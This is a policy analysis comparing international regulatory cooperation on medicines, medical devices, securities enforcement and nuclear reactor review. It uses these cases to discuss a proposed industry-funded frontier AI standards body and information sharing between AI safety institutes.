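In the early 1990s, medical device regulators and manufacturers from the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia formed the Global Harmonization Task Force. Company experts sat in its study groups alongside officials and helped write guidance on subjects such as classifying devices by risk and inspecting manufacturers' quality controls.

In 2011 medical device regulators decided to replace the Global Harmonization Task Force with the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). They wanted to bring in countries such as Brazil and China and speed up the work. They also wanted regulators to set the agenda, because regulators would have to put the results into practice. Only regulators sit on the forum's management committee, which makes its decisions. Manufacturers can still speak at open sessions, comment on drafts and join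 some working groups.

The forum kept much of the task force's guidance and added to it, notably on software. Its 2014 scheme ranks medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much a doctor relies on the program's output. Several members also take part in a programme that lets one audit of a manufacturer serve several countries.

In January 2025 the forum published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, building on a 2021 list by the American, Canadian and British regulators. Under the principles, developers should test a model on data they did not use to train it, since a model can score well on cases it has already seen. Both the training data and the test data should reflect the patients who will use the device. Developers should also test how well the doctor and the software perform together, and monitor the device after release. The principles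 contain no required scores or sample sizes, and members decide how to use them.

Regulators do not necessarily write stricter standards when companies have no vote. The machine-learning principles are much less demanding than the ICH's trial rules, though they also deal with a newer subject. Differences between the regulators don't explain this, because several, including the FDA, belong to both networks. *MHRA (UK) now also a full ICH Member* reports that Britain's regulator rejoined both as a full member after Brexit. Denying companies a vote did make clear who decides in the forum. Manufacturers still supply much of the evidence, and they can press their case with each national regulator.

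### The AI companies' standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. The new body would test models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

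Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

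OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported no consensus on how to proceed, so the body was still only a plan. The voluntary White House accord later that month relies on external auditors instead.

The table compares the plan with the two regulators' networks.

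| | ICH | IMDRF | Proposed AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's place | Trade associations are members | Consulted, with no vote | Three large developers are planning it |
| Final decision on standards | Regulators | Regulators | Not settled |
| Funding | Fees from regulators and industry | Regulators' own budgets | Mostly industry, under Hassabis's plan |
| Tests individual products | No | No | Yes, before release |
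| Who can keep a product off the market | National regulators | National regulators | Nobody at first; later, the review would be a condition of US release |

The ICH agrees on what evidence a company should produce but does not test medicines itself, and each regulator then judges the product. The AI body would both write the tests and run them on models from the companies that fund it. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The Council proposes that money from outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers could fund shared testing equipment.

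As safeguards, FINRA's board must have more governors from outside the industry than from within it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve FINRA's rules. Copying this model for AI would require an agency in the Commission's role, and no American agency has comparable powers over AI developers.

Competitors have also objected to who is writing the rules. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The early ICH was open to a similar complaint because generic drug makers were not members until the reform. But its founding associations each represented many companies, and they negotiated over test requirements. An agreement among a few rivals to delay their products would be much closer to what competition agencies prosecute, even if the rivals had a good reason. The Council on Foreign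 Relations also doubts that the EU, Britain, South Korea or Japan would accept international standards written by an industry-funded American body. The ICH avoided this problem by including regulators from three regions from the start.

### What industry membership depended on

Each regulator could refuse to approve a medicine, whatever the trade associations had agreed to. That power did not prevent a weak validation programme for the mouse tests, but it later let regulators demand larger studies without the companies' permission.

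The regulators also had scientists who could argue with the industry's. The FDA gave scientific reasons for rejecting the plan to drop a second species, and an agency without such expertise would have had little basis for refusing. Ward's point about comparable ability applies here, because an agency that cannot judge the evidence has to rely on others to do so.

Agreement on standards saved companies the cost of repeating studies and let them reach the market sooner, while regulators received files they could compare. Companies therefore had a reason to stay and share what they knew, even after they lost their vote on the final text.

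Regulators promised to apply the guidelines, and the ICH required candidates to show that they had already started doing so. Without that promise, companies would have had less reason to spend years of their experts' time on the drafts.

Finally, the members had time. The revision of E6 took five and a half years to reach its first final text, and the old version remained usable in the meantime. Regulators had several years to notice that the new mouse tests were missing too much, and while the problem lasted, the long rat study gave them a second chance to catch a dangerous drug.

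## Sharing confidential information for enforcement: securities regulators

Medicines regulators agree on guidelines that anyone can read, but securities regulators, who oversee trading in shares and other investments, also need to exchange confidential material, such as a suspect's bank records. Since 2002, members of IOSCO, their international organisation, have exchanged such material under a memorandum of understanding that is not legally binding. Some countries changed their laws so that their regulators could sign. Members exchanged information under the memorandum and its successor 6,359 times in 2024, according to IOSCO's *Annual Report*.

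The regulator of an exchange cannot order a foreign broker to open its files. Regulators first dealt with this through bilateral agreements, which IOSCO (2022) described as a complicated and cumbersome network. Connecting every pair among 130 regulators would require 8,385 such agreements.

### What signatories promise

IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002, revised 2012) lists what a signatory must be able to obtain for a foreign agency. This includes records complete enough to reconstruct a trade, showing who owned and controlled the account, what they bought or sold, when and at what price, which broker handled it, and how money moved through the bank and brokerage accounts. A signatory must also be able to identify the real owners of companies registered in its territory and to take or compel statements from witnesses. It also hands over any relevant documents already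 in its files.

Each signatory declares that no domestic secrecy law should stop it from collecting these records or passing them on. It also cannot refuse a request just because the conduct under investigation would be legal in its own country.

A regulator can refuse a request if helping would break its own country's law or if the request does not follow the memorandum's terms. It can usually also refuse if authorities in its country are already prosecuting the same people over the same facts, or have already punished them on the same charges. Finally, it can refuse on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest", which the memorandum does not define. A government could try to use that phrase to protect a well-connected trader, although its regulator would have to give reasons and discuss the refusal with the agency that asked.

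The agency that receives the records may use them for the purpose in its request and for closely related ones, such as a civil case or a criminal prosecution. It needs the supplier's consent for any other use. Both agencies keep the request confidential. If someone with legal authority demands the records, the receiving agency must warn the supplier before complying and claim any exemption the law offers. It may pass the records to a self-regulatory body such as FINRA only if that body can keep them confidential and will not use them for competitive advantage.

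### An insider-trading request

Insider trading means dealing in shares on the strength of important information that the public does not have. Suppose a company announces a takeover and its share price jumps by 40%. The regulator of the exchange finds that somebody bought $2m of the shares two days earlier through a foreign bank, but its own records stop at the bank's name. (The case is invented, but the steps follow the memorandum.)

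The regulator fills in IOSCO's standard request form. It describes the trades, names the law that the buyer may have broken and explains how the bank's records would help. It asks for the account-opening documents, six months of statements and the identity of the owner. It can also ask for special precautions, such as that the bank not alert its client. If the money is about to move, the regulator can telephone first and send the signed request afterwards.

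The bank's regulator considers whether it has grounds to refuse, then uses its own powers to order the bank to produce the file. The account belongs to a company, so the regulator finds out who controls it. The controller is the brother-in-law of a lawyer who worked on the takeover. The requesting agency wants a statement from him. Local officials take it under local procedures, but if their law permits, someone from the requesting agency can attend and supply questions.

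The asking agency can then put the records before a court or give them to prosecutors, and the proceedings can be public. The memorandum gives the suspect no right to block the request or exclude the evidence. The court's own rules of evidence still apply, and the court may want a certificate that a foreign bank's documents are genuine. The request form lets the agency specify how it wants the evidence supplied, so a careful agency will ask for the certificate at the start. If the tax authority later wanted the same records to look for undeclared income, the asking agency would probably need the foreign regulator's consent to share them.

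### Checking the law before the signature

A regulator needs certain legal powers to keep these promises, so IOSCO checks an applicant's domestic law before letting it sign. The applicant answers nine questions and attaches the statutes that support each answer. It must show, for instance, which law lets it obtain each kind of record, how long firms must keep those records, and whether it can help a foreign agency when it has no interest of its own in the case.

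According to IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, one of seven verification teams compares the applicant's answers with the statutes. The teams include members with experience in enforcement and cross-border requests, and an application moves to another team if a member has a conflict of interest. The applicant can respond to the draft report. The full screening group then makes a recommendation, and the chairs of three IOSCO bodies decide, subject to review by the board. Applications take several months on average.

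This test covers only an agency's legal authority. The signatories have to monitor afterwards how quickly and willingly it helps others. If a member stops cooperating, they can recommend a review, a public notice, suspension or expulsion. In 2024 IOSCO introduced a handbook with time limits for handling such cases, which suggests the earlier procedure had been too loose.

### How countries came to change their statutes

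An applicant that fails learns which power it lacks. It can then commit to seeking that power and join a separate public list, Appendix B, of members not yet able to sign. A regulator trying to persuade a reluctant ministry or parliament to grant it more powers can point out that foreign specialists have identified the gap in writing. The screening group will also assess a draft bill on request. A-Team Insight reported in 2010 that South Korea and Uruguay had closed the gaps in their powers and qualified as full signatories.

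IOSCO increased the pressure in stages. In 2005 it asked eligible members to sign by January 2010, or at least commit to seeking the necessary powers, and it made signing a condition for new members. In January 2010 it announced that it had reached this goal, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Completes Global Framework To Fight Against Cross-Border Market Abuse* (2010). But many members had only made the commitment. When IOSCO passed its next resolution that year, only 65 of the 115 eligible members had signed. The resolution set a deadline of January 2013 for those on the waiting list and called for public lists of members that had failed to apply.

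By the time of the 2013 resolution, 97 members had signed and 28 had not. IOSCO (2013) then imposed penalties on the remaining members in steps:

| From | Penalty for members that had not signed |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2013 | No new candidates for leadership posts |
| 31 March 2014 | Request to give up leadership posts they already held |
| 30 June 2014 | Suspension from policy committees |
| 30 September 2014 | Suspension of voting rights |

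The resolution also suggested that members take precautions when dealing with firms linked to these countries. Investment Executive reported that Hong Kong's regulator already had a measure of this kind for overseas companies seeking a listing. Such precautions were potentially more serious than losing a committee seat, because they could affect a country's companies as well as its regulator.

Seven ordinary members had still not signed at the end of 2024. Most of the growth in signatories came before the penalties began, so much of it was probably due to the lists, the deadlines, IOSCO's technical help and the ability to ask every other signatory for help. The penalties may have mattered more for the members that signed late, some of which had little part in writing the standard, but ordinary delays in passing laws could also explain why they were late.

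The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 131 by the time IOSCO set out its 2026 work programme. Belize joined in May 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). Members exchanged information 56 times in 2003, 526 times in 2006 and 5,532 times in 2021. Regulators use the memorandum, but the figures don't measure how many cases it helped to win. More cross-border trading would also have raised the number of requests anyway.

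### What the enhanced memorandum added

IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016), which opened to applications in 2017, covers more kinds of evidence than the earlier memorandum. At another signatory's request, an agency can obtain the working papers behind a company's audit, compel a witness to attend in person, and freeze a suspect's assets where its law allows. Where it doesn't, the agency can help the requesting agency use other legal procedures.

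Signatories on the main list can also supply telephone and internet subscriber records. In the invented case, the bank file shows the trade but not the tip. Telephone records could show that the lawyer called his brother-in-law an hour before the purchase, but not what he said. Regulators can obtain recordings of conversations only from firms they oversee. A regulator without these communications powers can join a second list, which carries the other obligations.

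The 2016 text also requires an agency to acknowledge a request within seven working days and, if asked for a progress report, to reply within another seven. These deadlines do not cover the evidence itself, which a bank or court may take much longer to produce.

Regulators have signed the enhanced memorandum more slowly than they signed the first. Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined 27 existing signatories in May 2025, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. That made 30 after eight years, compared with 65 for the 2002 memorandum over the same length of time. IOSCO set up a working group to find out why members were not applying as fast as it had expected. One likely reason is that access to telephone records raises privacy objections that access to a broker's trading records does not.

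Privacy law can also hinder exchanges of information that regulators have already agreed to. In 2019, European and other financial authorities needed a further arrangement, with its own safeguards, to transfer personal data out of the European Economic Area. By the end of 2024, 63 IOSCO members had signed it.

### Did cooperation change anything?

Countries signed the memorandum in different years, so researchers can compare those that had just joined with those that had not yet joined. This helps separate the memorandum's effect from events that hit every market at once, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Roger Silvers used this approach in *Cross-Border Cooperation between Securities Regulators* (2020) and linked the memorandum to more cross-border enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Regulatory Cooperation and Foreign Portfolio Investment* (2020), by Mark Lang, Mark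 Maffett, James Omartian and Silvers, linked it to greater investment by foreign mutual funds.

Both results are plausible, since investors should be more willing to buy foreign shares if someone can pursue the people who cheat them. But countries did not sign at random. A government that rewrote its securities law to pass IOSCO's test may have been making other reforms that attracted investors. The new powers could also have improved domestic enforcement, even if no foreign agency ever sent a request. The studies are therefore better evidence for the combined effect of signing and legal reform than for the effect of information exchange alone.

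### What AI institutes might share

The mission statement of the AI institutes' network commits members only to sharing information "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggested what this could mean for the British and American institutes, which have better access to information because leading developers are based in their countries. She argued that sharing would help the network to reach consensus, build trust and spread the work among more institutes.

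Under her framework, the institutes ask whether information that would be useful to share is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security. If both answers are no, they should share it. If either answer is clearly yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases one at a time.

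| Advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Preliminary research; forecasts and risk estimates; detailed testing methods; test results after a model's release |
| Withhold from the network for now | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; developers' trade secrets; detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

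Securities regulators have exchanged suspects' bank records for more than 20 years, even though such records would fail the first question. One reason is that the regulators can compel banks to supply the records. The British and American AI institutes mostly rely on developers' consent, and Thurnherr worried that developers would withhold information if the institutes shared it too widely. She noted that this concern could become less important if the institutes gained the power to compel disclosure.

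The consequences of a leak are also different. Evidence about a past offence usually concerns a few people and completed trades. A leak could expose an innocent client's finances or let a suspect hide money, which is serious, but it would rarely help anyone commit a new offence. Much of the evidence may become public in court anyway.

A developer's secrets can remain valuable for much longer. If someone stole a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), they could run the model themselves, and nobody could reliably recover every copy. A promise to use the weights only for a stated purpose would not help once they had reached someone who never made that promise.

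A finding about a dangerous capability is harder to handle, because other institutes may urgently need it. Suppose testers discover that an unreleased model can break into a widely used hospital system. Other governments would want to know before release, so hospitals could fix the weakness. But a detailed report could show an attacker where to look, and the testers' methods might draw out the same ability in other models. Thurnherr's framework would withhold such a result from the network until the model was on sale. Sharing it then would damage developers' trust less, but the warning would also be less useful. A short warning without the method might be a reasonable compromise.

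Securities regulators also usually know what to ask for, because they have already seen a suspicious trade. AI institutes cannot request findings that they do not know exist, so they would need to rely much more on unprompted warnings. Under IOSCO's memorandum, signatories should send useful information without waiting for a request, but the detailed procedures mostly cover answering requests. IOSCO was still preparing guidance on good practice for unprompted sharing in 2024, more than two decades after the memorandum began.

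### The conditions the mechanism relied on

Before regulators joined, IOSCO checked that they had the legal power to obtain the evidence. They could therefore promise help even if the bank or broker that held the records would not hand them over voluntarily.

The regulators also had a common interest in catching fraud, and Verdier attributes the memorandum's success to this. An agency that spent time on a foreign request might need a favour later. Some countries had reasons to protect secrecy instead, but it mattered to them that they could lose the votes, influence and recognition that came with IOSCO membership.

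Each request concerned a particular investigation, so an agency could judge what it was releasing and refuse a request without ending the relationship. Applicants had to show that they could keep foreign material confidential, so domestic law protected the records after they arrived.

Countries also had years to change their statutes. In the meantime, regulators that had not signed the memorandum could still cooperate under older bilateral agreements, and signatories could work with each other as their number gradually grew.

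## Several regulators reviewing one design: nuclear reactors

Securities regulators mostly help one another after someone may have broken the law. Nuclear regulators have worked together at an earlier stage, examining the same reactor design while companies were still finishing it. In such a joint review, the regulators share questions, calculations and findings, but each decides for itself whether to license the reactor. Two regulators can approve a cooling pump that a third rejects after the same review. Under mutual recognition, a regulator instead accepts another's certificate or inspection as equal to its own and need not repeat the work.

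The American and British AI institutes worked in a similar way when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, though neither had a licensing decision to make.

### A working group for each reactor

In 2005 the American, French and Finnish regulators were cooperating on licensing the EPR, a large reactor from the French company Areva. A year later they turned this cooperation into the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), with staff from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) as its secretariat. Ten regulators took part at first, and 16 had joined by 2017, according to MDEP's *Phase 1 Summary Report 2006-2021*.

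Most of the work took place in groups that each covered one design. By 2018 there had been six, for American, Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Russian reactors. Within the groups, specialists met in subgroups on subjects such as severe accidents. Only regulators that were reviewing a design, or expected to, had a reason to join its group, and they usually left when their own project ended. Finland, for instance, left two groups after its plans for a fourth reactor at Olkiluoto collapsed in 2015.

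Three other groups dealt with problems common to many designs. One compared the engineering codes that countries use for parts under pressure. Another wrote 13 common positions on digital control systems. The third arranged inspections of component makers. One regulator led each inspection under its own rules, while others took part and used any results that applied to their own rules.

A common position is a short public document in which regulators set out what they agree on. It lists which of them support the text, which have no objection and which disagree. Where the members could not agree, they often published a technical report on how their requirements differed. By the end of 2021 they had produced 39 common positions and 43 technical reports. None of these obliged a regulator to license anything.

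### The EPR's control systems

The EPR group first met in January 2008. Britain, China and Canada soon joined the three founders, followed by India and Sweden. Canada left in 2012 after finishing its review, the United States stopped taking part in 2016 because its review was suspended, and Sweden left in 2019 when its project ended. China, Finland, France and Britain went on to license the reactor.

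The group's best-known work was on the systems that operate the plant. Control systems run a reactor from day to day, and safety systems take over when something goes wrong, for example by shutting the reactor down. Engineers try to keep the two independent so that one fault cannot disable both.

At Flamanville 3, the French EPR, two computer platforms shared these jobs. Teleperm XS was made for the nuclear industry and only protected the reactor. SPPA-T2000 was an ordinary industrial system that ran the plant in normal conditions but also carried out some protective functions, as the French regulator, ASN (2012), explained. In the version proposed for Britain, the systems exchanged a great deal of data. Both platforms also came originally from the same company, so they might have contained the same software errors.

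A shared error makes a backup much less useful. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each platform fails once in every 10,000 times the reactor needs it. If the failures are unrelated, both platforms will fail together once in 100 million times. But if one in every 100 failures of the first comes from an error that the second also contains, both will fail about once in a million times, or 100 times as often. The British regulator objected that Areva and EDF, the French state-owned electricity company, had claimed such high reliability for the two platforms that they could dismiss a joint failure as "incredible".

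Finland's regulator, STUK, first raised concerns about the EPR's control and safety systems in December 2008. Britain made them a formal issue in April 2009, and France told EDF in October that it could not confirm the safety of the industrial platform. On 2 November the three regulators published their *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). According to the statement, the original design did not comply with the independence principle because the control and safety systems were too closely connected. The companies had agreed to change the design, and the regulators expected the solutions to be similar in each country but "not necessarily identical".

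World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* reports that Areva replied that nobody had questioned the reactor's actual safety, and promised to answer the French regulator's questions by the end of the year. Each regulator had already raised the problem separately before the joint statement, but they had been meeting for nearly two years and may have improved one another's questions. Having three regulators object in public also made it harder for Areva to treat the objection as peculiar to one country.

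### Different answers to the same problem

In France, EDF copied some of the industrial platform's protective functions onto Teleperm XS, so that the reactor would still have them if the industrial platform failed during certain accidents. ASN lifted its reservations in April 2012. It had presented its conclusions to the other regulators that January, and the American, British and Finnish regulators said they would continue their own analysis.

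World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* describes the more extensive changes that EDF and Areva made for Britain. The most important safety systems would send data to the less important ones but receive none from them. Operators would have simple hard-wired displays and controls in case the computer screens failed. The companies also raised the engineering standard of important control systems, claimed less reliability for the two computer platforms, and added a safety system that did not use computers. If such a system failed one time in 1,000 and shared none of the computers' faults, all three systems in the invented example would fail together only about one time in a billion.

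STUK was satisfied with the proposed changes in June 2010 but wanted clearer documents. It did not approve the overall design of the control systems until April 2014, and it still asked for more analysis of possible failures. Dalton (2014) reported in *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System* that the project was by then about seven years late, partly because of the time spent checking the documents for these systems. Finland and France were already building their reactors when the problem came up, which made changes harder, whereas British rules required the companies to finish the studies before construction.

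The regulators agreed on a common position in December 2010, based on what they had learned, and later revised it. Five regulators supported the text of MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), and India had no objection. They had found no significant design problems in Teleperm XS itself. They supported backup systems but warned that each one adds maintenance, and that faults affecting several safety systems at once usually come from bad maintenance or calibration rather than bad design. They also found few rules on how simple a control system should be, so they passed the question to the group on digital controls, which issued a common position on simplicity in 2013.

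### Why the built plants still differ

At the start, the regulators thought they were reviewing a standard design. As they compared notes, they found that the Finnish, French, British and Chinese versions had different backup systems, different ways of ranking equipment by its importance to safety, and different rules for which command takes priority. They attributed these differences partly to their own requirements and partly to the choices of customers and designers.

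There was a public argument over how much of the difference at Britain's Hinkley Point C was the regulator's fault. In January 2024 EDF announced higher costs and a later opening. BBC's *Hinkley C* quoted a letter to staff in which the project's managing director said British regulations had required 7,000 substantial design changes, with 35% more steel and 25% more concrete.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which had taken over as Britain's nuclear regulator, then reviewed its own part in the changes (ONR, 2024). It estimated that about 5,000 of them came from the basic design phase between 2014 and 2018, and 2,000 from the detailed design in 2019. EDF classed 7% of the later group, or about 140, as having a significant impact, a category that included some changes made for reasons of cost or schedule. There was no breakdown of the earlier 5,000. During the design assessment before the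 site licence, EDF and Areva had proposed just 82 changes, some in response to regulators and others because of experience at other EPRs.

ONR had an interest in this conclusion, and it could not establish whether EDF had compared Hinkley with Flamanville like for like. But ONR's figures make it hard to believe that safety regulators demanded most of the 7,000 changes. ONR also conceded that the changes it had asked for took more effort than the companies had estimated.

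Some of the remaining differences are in how regulators pursue the same aim. A reactor's pressure vessel must not break, since nothing could contain the consequences. Britain therefore requires extra tests of how well the steel resists cracking, while France has additional requirements on how uniform the steel is in the vessel's domes. ONR thinks its own tests cover the same concern, but a company that wants to build in both countries must meet both sets of requirements.

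A design change made for one country could carry over to reactors built elsewhere. To meet British expectations, the designers added a short length of straight pipe to the main cooling circuit, which reduced the number of welds that inspectors could not fully examine. ONR understands that future EPRs will include the change.

### What the regulators saved, and what they could not share

The members judged the EPR group a success when it closed. In MDEP's *EPR Working Group Closure Report* (2021), they wrote that they could rely in part on one another's conclusions, or take "some credit" for them, without repeating all the work. They also set out how a company could rely on special tests that another operator had run on the first reactor of a type, such as measurements of vibration inside the reactor vessel. A later plant may then not have to repeat those tests. Members of the group went to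 see such tests at Taishan 1 in China.

It is hard to tell how much time this saved, because the programme's closing summary describes greater efficiency but gives no figure for hours. Participants wrote these evaluations themselves, but they were frank about what had gone badly. They named "other regulatory work of higher priority" as by far the biggest obstacle to taking part. Projects were also at different stages, so a subject that was urgent for one regulator might be old or premature for another.

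Confidential information was harder to deal with. Companies and governments treat some design details as trade secrets, and export licences can restrict who receives them. MDEP kept its documents in a password-protected library open only to participating regulators, but members still found some material too difficult to distribute. They concluded that they had "only partially" reached their goal of sharing information.

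The subgroup on probabilistic safety assessment, a method of estimating how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident, partly got around this. It invited the reactor's designers and licence applicants to explain selected details, and they let its members use some of the confidential results. The subgroup traced differences between the national estimates to modelling assumptions, reliability data, the designs and how the plants would operate. Basel's supervisors had similar trouble comparing banks' own risk models.

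Members also found that regulators could become less open with one another when industry representatives were in the room, although they needed those representatives to answer specific questions. A plant's owner could not tell its national regulator about EPR projects abroad, but the regulators could discuss them freely within the group.

### A smaller programme with different members

MDEP still runs, but without the three regulators that started it. In 2021 it closed its groups on the EPR and on an American and a Korean design because the groups had completed their plans. Regulators interested in the EPR moved to a forum under another NEA committee, where they could discuss operating reactors as well as designs. Finland left MDEP in June 2022 after cancelling a project with a Russian-designed reactor, and Britain left at the end of that year when plans to build a Chinese design there fell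 through, according to MDEP's *Annual Report Covering Activities from July 2021 to June 2023* (2026).

The remaining members are Argentina, China, Hungary, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. A Russian official chaired the programme from 2022 until September 2025, when the members elected a Turkish successor and made the Russian official vice-chair, although Russia is suspended from the NEA itself. NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP)* lists four working groups, one each on a Russian design, a Chinese design, gas-cooled reactors and small water-cooled reactors. The last two began work in late 2024. This continuity suggests that technical cooperation can outlast some political quarrels, but the programme no longer connects these countries with the American, French and British regulators.

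### Joint reviews of small reactors

Joint review may be more useful for small reactors than for large ones, because developers hope to make many identical small units in factories and sell them in several countries. Redesigning the reactor for each country would eliminate much of the saving from mass production.

France led an early test of joint review with regulators from Finland and the Czech Republic. They spent a year reviewing NUWARD, a small reactor that EDF was developing, before anyone applied for a licence. The review covered six subjects, including cooling systems that work without pumps, the risks of putting two reactors in one building, and the computer codes that EDF planned to use. The regulators published their report in September 2023, and regulators from Poland, Sweden and the Netherlands joined a second phase, according to World Nuclear News' *Second phase of Nuward review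 completed*. But in 2024 EDF dropped the original design for a simpler one. An early review can influence a design while changes are still cheap, but regulators may spend time on a design that nobody builds.

The American and Canadian regulators signed a memorandum on advanced reactors in 2019 and then worked together on the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor from GE Hitachi. Canada authorised construction of the first one, at Darlington in Ontario, in April 2025. The Tennessee Valley Authority applied to build one in the United States the following month. The American regulator could draw on the earlier joint work, but Canada's licence did not determine the outcome of the American application.

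In 2022 the IAEA began a wider effort, the Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative. Its regulatory side has worked on how regulators can share information, review a design jointly before licensing, and use each other's completed reviews. A separate industry track covers matters such as common engineering codes.

In September 2025 the American and British governments agreed that each country's regulator could use safety assessments the other had already made. They hoped this would cut licensing time from three or four years to about two. This goes beyond joint review because a regulator would rely on work it had not taken part in, though it would still make its own decision.

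Britain's rules make it harder for its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to rely on American reviews. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) describes the British system as mostly goal-based and the American one as traditionally rule-based, though moving towards goals for advanced reactors. A British developer must show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, whereas an American developer has usually shown that it meets detailed requirements. ONR could reuse an American calculation of how hot the fuel gets in an accident, for example, but would still have to ask whether a reasonable further measure would make the reactor safer.

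The taskforce's interim report identified the lack of mutual recognition as a barrier, according to CMS's *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce publishes Interim Report on UK nuclear regulatory system*. Early in 2026, the British government said it expected to complete its reforms by the end of 2027, subject to legislation, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. It will therefore take longer to see whether the agreement with the United States makes licensing faster.

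### What made joint review possible

Each regulator could refuse a licence, so the companies had to supply the design and deal with objections. Areva had to take the 2009 joint statement seriously because its design needed separate approval from each of the three regulators that signed the statement. Each regulator also had the authority at home to keep asking for changes after another country's regulator was satisfied, which protected safety but meant that the plants differed between countries.

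The regulators already agreed on the main principles. The IAEA's safety standards gave them a common starting point, and keeping control and safety systems independent of each other was accepted practice before any of them saw the EPR design. They had less need to argue about the principle itself, so they could spend their meetings on whether a particular design met it.

The EPR also changed slowly enough for several teams to study it over years. Its regulators issued a common position in 2010 that was still worth revising ten years later. But their reviews only partly overlapped, and the regulators had less to offer each other when one was inspecting a finished plant and another had yet to receive an application.

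Agencies had to spare specialists for work that did not directly advance their own cases, and members left when they no longer had a project at home. Agencies also needed rules for handling secrets and, for the most sensitive details, the companies' consent. Their legal power to demand a design from its maker did not include the right to share it with a foreign regulator.

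## Agreed safety levels and peer review: European nuclear regulators

The regulators who reviewed the EPR together could press for changes before it produced any power. They had less room to change the reactors already running in Europe, whose designs spanned several decades and followed different national rules. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) agreed on a list of minimum requirements for these reactors, and its members checked one another's rules against it. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, Europe's regulators carried out a similar peer review of the plants themselves.

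### EU enlargement

In the late 1990s, seven countries with nuclear reactors were applying to join the EU. The Bundesumweltministerium's *WENRA* lists them as Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Most of their reactors were Soviet designs, and EU governments asked their own regulators whether the reactors were safe. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) began in 1999, when the heads of ten regulators from the EU and Switzerland decided to answer that question together.

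Nuclear Engineering International reported that the regulators thought the design flaws at Ignalina in Lithuania could not realistically be fixed. They expected the Czech plant at Dukovany to meet Western standards but had doubts about Temelín, and complained that the Czechs had not given them enough detail. The EU turned the findings into recommendations for the accession negotiations. Lithuania agreed to close Ignalina and shut down its last reactor at the end of 2009. WENRA had no power to close the plant, but the EU could refuse to admit Lithuania.

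The regulators had judged the applicants by "Western" standards that nobody had written down in one place. Each country had developed its own rules from the IAEA's safety standards. In November 1999 WENRA set up a working group to compare these rules, and in 2003 it admitted the regulators of the seven applicants. These new members, whose plants WENRA had examined, could now question the older members about the plants in their own countries.

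### Reference levels and grades

A reference level is a short requirement that each country should have in its published rules and every operating plant should meet. For each subject, one country drafted the levels by selecting the most important IAEA requirements, and the others commented. A member could also propose a stricter requirement from its own law, and the group could adopt it by majority vote. The levels were minimums, so a country with tougher rules still complied.

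The first full set covered 18 subjects, which WENRA calls issues, from fire protection to staff training. For each level, seventeen countries then reported whether a published national rule contained it and whether all their operating plants had put it into practice. For each question, an A meant yes, a B meant the country could justify the difference, and a C meant it had a gap to close.

Officials from other countries questioned these answers in panels. If they found a justification too weak, the country had to provide better evidence or accept a C. WENRA (2006) published the combined results, which cover almost 5,000 grades for each question:

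| Grade | Written rules | Practice at plants |
|---|---|---|
| A: matches the level | 55% | 88% |
| B: justified difference | 4% | 6% |
| C: gap to close | 41% | 6% |

Both columns are imprecise. Over 18 months the panels became stricter and began looking for each keyword of a safety level in the national text, so one missing word could turn an A into a C. Members regraded their earlier answers by the stricter method. The figures for plants are probably less reliable than those for rules, because panels could read the rules but mostly had to trust each regulator's account of what its plants did. WENRA warned readers not to use the grades to rank countries by safety.

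Published rules mattered even if most plants already complied, because they are harder to drop quietly than voluntary agreements. WENRA refused to count voluntary agreements between regulators and operators, since there was no guarantee that these would survive economic pressure or a change of management.

### Missing the 2010 deadline

The members promised to close the gaps by 2010. Each published an action plan, and WENRA checked progress every year. By the deadline, all had improved their rules but several had not finished. WENRA (2011) attributed this partly to the number of documents to rewrite. Some rules also needed approval from a government or parliament, which the regulators could not hurry. Germany had started with 90 Cs, and Czech law had fallen short on 172 of 288 levels. In France, ASN, the nuclear regulator, expected to finish only in July 2013.

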